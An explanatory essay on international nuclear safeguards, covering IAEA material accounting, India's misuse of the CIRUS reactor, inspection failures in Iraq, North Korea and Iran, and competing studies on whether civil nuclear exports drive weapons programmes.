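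Nuclear material is easiest to account for at a power station, where the fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies. It is harder to account for in a reprocessing plant, where it is dissolved in acid and spread through pipes and tanks. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors reduce the problem by checking the balance more often and monitoring the plant continuously, but the difficulty of accounting is one reason governments worry more about exports of reprocessing plants than of power reactors.

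If the figures do not add up, the IAEA's director general reports to its board of 35 member states. The board can find a country in breach of its obligations and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

### CIRUS, a reactor without inspectors

In 1955 Canada offered India a research reactor, called CIRUS, as development aid, and the two governments signed an agreement the next year. The United States supplied the heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. This design suited India, which could make the fuel itself. It also meant no supplier could shut down the reactor by withholding enriched fuel.

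India promised Canada that it would use the CIRUS reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and gave the United States a similar promise about the reactor's heavy water. Neither agreement provided for international inspection. The reactor started up in 1960. Four years later, India opened a reprocessing plant and began extracting plutonium from the reactor's used fuel.

In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India against using Canadian help to make an explosive. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise. India had not invented the phrase, as the United States had already studied using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. But a device for digging a canal works the same way as a bomb, and the agreement had not clearly ruled out such devices.

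Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the test and ended it in 1976. It could not take back the CIRUS reactor, which ran until 2010. Inspection might not have prevented the test, since India could have built another reactor with what it had learned. But inspectors would have recorded the plutonium leaving CIRUS in the 1960s, when Canada and the United States could still have withheld substantial help.

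The test led the main exporters to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its first published guidelines, in 1978, called for IAEA inspection of exported items and a promise from buyers not to use them for any kind of nuclear explosion. The rules then tightened, as *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) describes. From 1978 the United States required its customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992. The group exempted India from this condition in 2008.

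### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors who visited its declared reactors in the 1980s reported nothing missing, but the weapons programme was elsewhere. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely without other countries' knowledge. It was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War led to the programme's destruction.

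American intelligence also misjudged how Iraq would pursue a bomb. A 1983 CIA report, which Miller quotes, found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" and assumed that Iraq would first need a large foreign reactor. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq did plan to take the inspected fuel from its research reactors and make a bomb quickly, but the war interrupted the plan.

Before 1991 inspectors mostly checked whether a government's declarations were correct, and had few ways to find out whether they were complete. The Additional Protocol of 1997 was meant to close this gap. A state that accepts it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at a day's notice or less, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material, which can reveal enrichment or reprocessing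 long after the material has gone.

The protocol is voluntary, though about 140 states now have it in force. It can't guarantee that inspectors will find a well-hidden plant. Scott Kemp, whose research Miller cites, concluded that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build gas centrifuges, the machines now used for most enrichment, and run them with almost no outward signs. Most countries that had developed centrifuges on their own had done so undetected.

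### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors to its main nuclear site until 1992. By then it had secretly built a reactor and begun work on a reprocessing plant. It told the IAEA that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and according to Miller, the IAEA concluded that the country had probably produced enough for one or two bombs.

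The accounting had worked, exposing a false declaration within months. But when the IAEA asked to examine two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its departure, and in 1994 agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, then announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. It extracted the plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods that had spent eight years under IAEA monitoring, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006.

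Monitoring probably delayed the use of that plutonium by most of a decade, which was a benefit even though the safeguard eventually failed. North Korea lacked a strong reason to stay. The power reactors it had been promised were years from completion, so leaving did not cut off its electricity.

### Do civil exports lead to weapons programmes?

These cases show how safeguards can fail, but not whether civil exports made nuclear weapons more common overall. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined that question using more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats.

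Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor appeared to raise the risk of proliferation, and Fuhrmann concluded that no kind of nuclear assistance was "proliferation-proof". On this account, civil help makes a bomb cheaper and quicker to build, so a leader who later feels threatened is more tempted to try to build one.

#### Miller's test

Miller asked a narrower question, whether countries with nuclear energy programmes were more likely to seek weapons. He compared countries with and without power reactors, using annual country data from 1954 to 2000.

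| Country's power reactors | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a year | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| None running | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| At least one running | 0.17% | 592 |
| None running or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| At least one running or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |

The two definitions of an energy programme give opposite results because the dataset contains so few weapons programme starts. Multiplying the percentages by the number of observations gives about 15 starts in total, with only one in a country with a running power reactor and four in countries with one running or under construction. A single doubtful case, such as Iran, can therefore change the result. Iran is doubtful because war had halted work on its reactor when its weapons programme began.

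Countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build anyway. To separate these influences, Miller used logistic regression:

log odds of starting a weapons programme = α + β × energy programme + other influences

Here β measures how much the odds differ between countries with and without an energy programme, after controlling for other influences. The nine versions of the model used three measures of an energy programme and different sets of controls. β was negative in seven versions, meaning lower odds for countries with a programme, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 95 per cent level in any of the nine.

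In the version of the analysis that allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with reactors running or under construction had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme. If the yearly chance is 0.20 per cent without such reactors, it would be about 0.28 per cent with them. Over thirty years, the chance would be 8 per cent instead of 6 per cent. Industrial capacity had a far larger effect, multiplying the odds by about seven.

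Miller admits that any effect is hard to detect with so few cases, but replies that most of the estimates were small and negative, which would be surprising if energy programmes were a major cause. This is a reasonable answer to claims of a very large effect. It does not rule out a moderate one, because the nine models reuse the same 15 or so events and so are not independent.

Among countries that pursued nuclear weapons after 1954, four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. That difference is too small to mean much, and it depends partly on how one classifies North Korea.

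#### Why the two studies differ

Fuhrmann counted agreements, while Miller counted reactors that countries were building or running. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power station. Miller also left out research reactors such as CIRUS, the best-known case of a civil export being misused, which falls within Fuhrmann's subject.

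Both could therefore be right. Research reactors, training and reprocessing technology may help a country towards a bomb, while power stations add fairly little to that danger. Four scholars responded to Fuhrmann in *International Security* (*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had separately found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received especially sensitive help, such as enrichment or reprocessing technology or bomb designs.

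Cause and effect may also run the other way. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil agreements, because they provide training and a respectable explanation for buying equipment. Miller tried to limit this problem by comparing each year's reactors with weapons decisions in the following year, but a government may plan much more than a year ahead. Sweden, for example, designed its energy programme in the 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb.

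Civil nuclear help can even weaken a weapons programme. Jacques Hymans argues in *Security Studies* that foreign training gives scientists contacts abroad and makes them readier to object or emigrate. Yugoslavia received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and European countries when controls were minimal, and Hymans concludes that these ties hastened the collapse of its nuclear programme. One country is weak evidence for a general rule, but the case is a reason not to assume that transferred knowledge always stays in the country that received it.

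#### Scrutiny and the threat to cut off fuel

Miller thinks nuclear energy programmes make a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. Part of the political difficulty is that these programmes attract scrutiny. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries' weapons programmes, analysts underestimated progress 15 per cent of the time if the country had an energy programme and 52 per cent of the time if it did not.

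But they were hardly more accurate. By the same figures, they were right about 37 per cent of the time in the first group and 33 per cent in the second. They mostly erred in the opposite direction, overestimating progress in 48 per cent of assessments of countries with energy programmes. Greater suspicion reduces the chance of missing a bomb, but it also produces false alarms, which can lead to needless sanctions or worse.

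Countries seeking nuclear weapons faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years when they had nuclear energy programmes and 9 per cent of the years when they did not. Such sanctions are especially harmful to a country that needs foreign fuel. When Taiwanese officials discussed American demands about their nuclear programme in 1977, most said Taiwan must accept them because nuclear power would soon provide half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar pressure from the United States and Canada. Both Taiwan and South Korea gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, although threats to withdraw American military protection mattered too.

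Sweden's plan to produce both electricity and a bomb failed for a related reason. Its reactors used American heavy water, and the cheaper designs it later preferred needed American enriched fuel, which came with inspections.

These results reflect the combined effect of inspection, intelligence and sanctions, so they don't show how much inspection contributes on its own. No country is known to have built a bomb from material taken while IAEA inspectors were monitoring it. That record is encouraging, but it exists partly because governments that wanted bombs built uninspected plants or, like North Korea, expelled the inspectors first.

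### Iran since the 2025 attacks

Iran remains in the NPT, but inspectors can no longer account for its most dangerous material. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. The agency planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. The inspection never took place. The agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

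The last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, at 60 per cent, was 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). This contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity, though Iran would need to enrich it further for a typical weapon. Some of it may lie under rubble, but nobody outside Iran can verify that.

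Access has since worsened. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) said its inspectors had returned to many of the sites the attacks had not touched. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that a new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In June the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume under an interim deal between the United States and Iran (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). They had not resumed at the bombed sites by November, when *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station.

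Iran argues that continuing attacks make normal inspection "materially impracticable", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from PressTV, an Iranian state outlet. Iran's ambassador also disputed the IAEA's account in the *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026). Inspectors and staff were in danger during the fighting, but the United States, Britain, France and Germany say that the inspectors are ready and there is now no technical obstacle. This makes the continued refusal look more like a political choice.

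The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, so they may well have delayed a bomb. They also caused inspectors to lose track of Iran's enriched uranium. Before the attacks, inspectors knew roughly how much there was and where it was. Even if Iran lets them back in, they will have to reconstruct more than a year of missing records, and a shortfall might mean either that Iran hid the uranium or that the bombing scattered it.

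Bushehr is the exception because it has the safeguards that civil exports were supposed to have. Russia supplied the reactor, provides its fuel and takes back the used fuel. Iran's enrichment programme, by contrast, began with centrifuge designs from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and export conditions did not apply to those designs.

### What made the safeguards last

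Nuclear safeguards have lasted best where the material was scarce and easy to track. When someone diverts uranium, less of it remains, so inspectors can look for a shortfall. Counting would not reveal that software had been copied, because the original file stays in place.

Safeguards also lasted where a customer needed regular supplies from a small group of exporters. Miller counted 31 countries with operating nuclear energy programmes in 2017, but only twelve that made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of the twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a country that broke the rules could not easily find another source. India's CIRUS reactor, by contrast, ran on fuel that India could make itself, and it had no inspectors to detect the diversion.

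Dependence matters only if suppliers are willing to exploit it. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when other foreign-policy aims seemed more important, and both countries eventually built nuclear arsenals. Turkey has comparable power over its drone customers but seems to have rarely used it.

Even successful safeguards have left many countries close to being able to build a bomb. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons. Some of them could probably build weapons fairly quickly if they left the treaty. That is much better than having 21 more nuclear-armed countries, but the safeguards must keep working for as long as the facilities and expertise exist.

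The small group of suppliers is also changing. By 2017 American companies had won contracts for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the leading exporter. Some researchers fear that competition among suppliers will weaken export conditions, as it seems to have done for armed drones. Miller advises the United States not to insist that its customers renounce enrichment and reprocessing, because they can buy from Russia without that condition. Russia still limits what customers can do with a reactor by supplying the fuel and taking it back, but Russia decides when to use that control.
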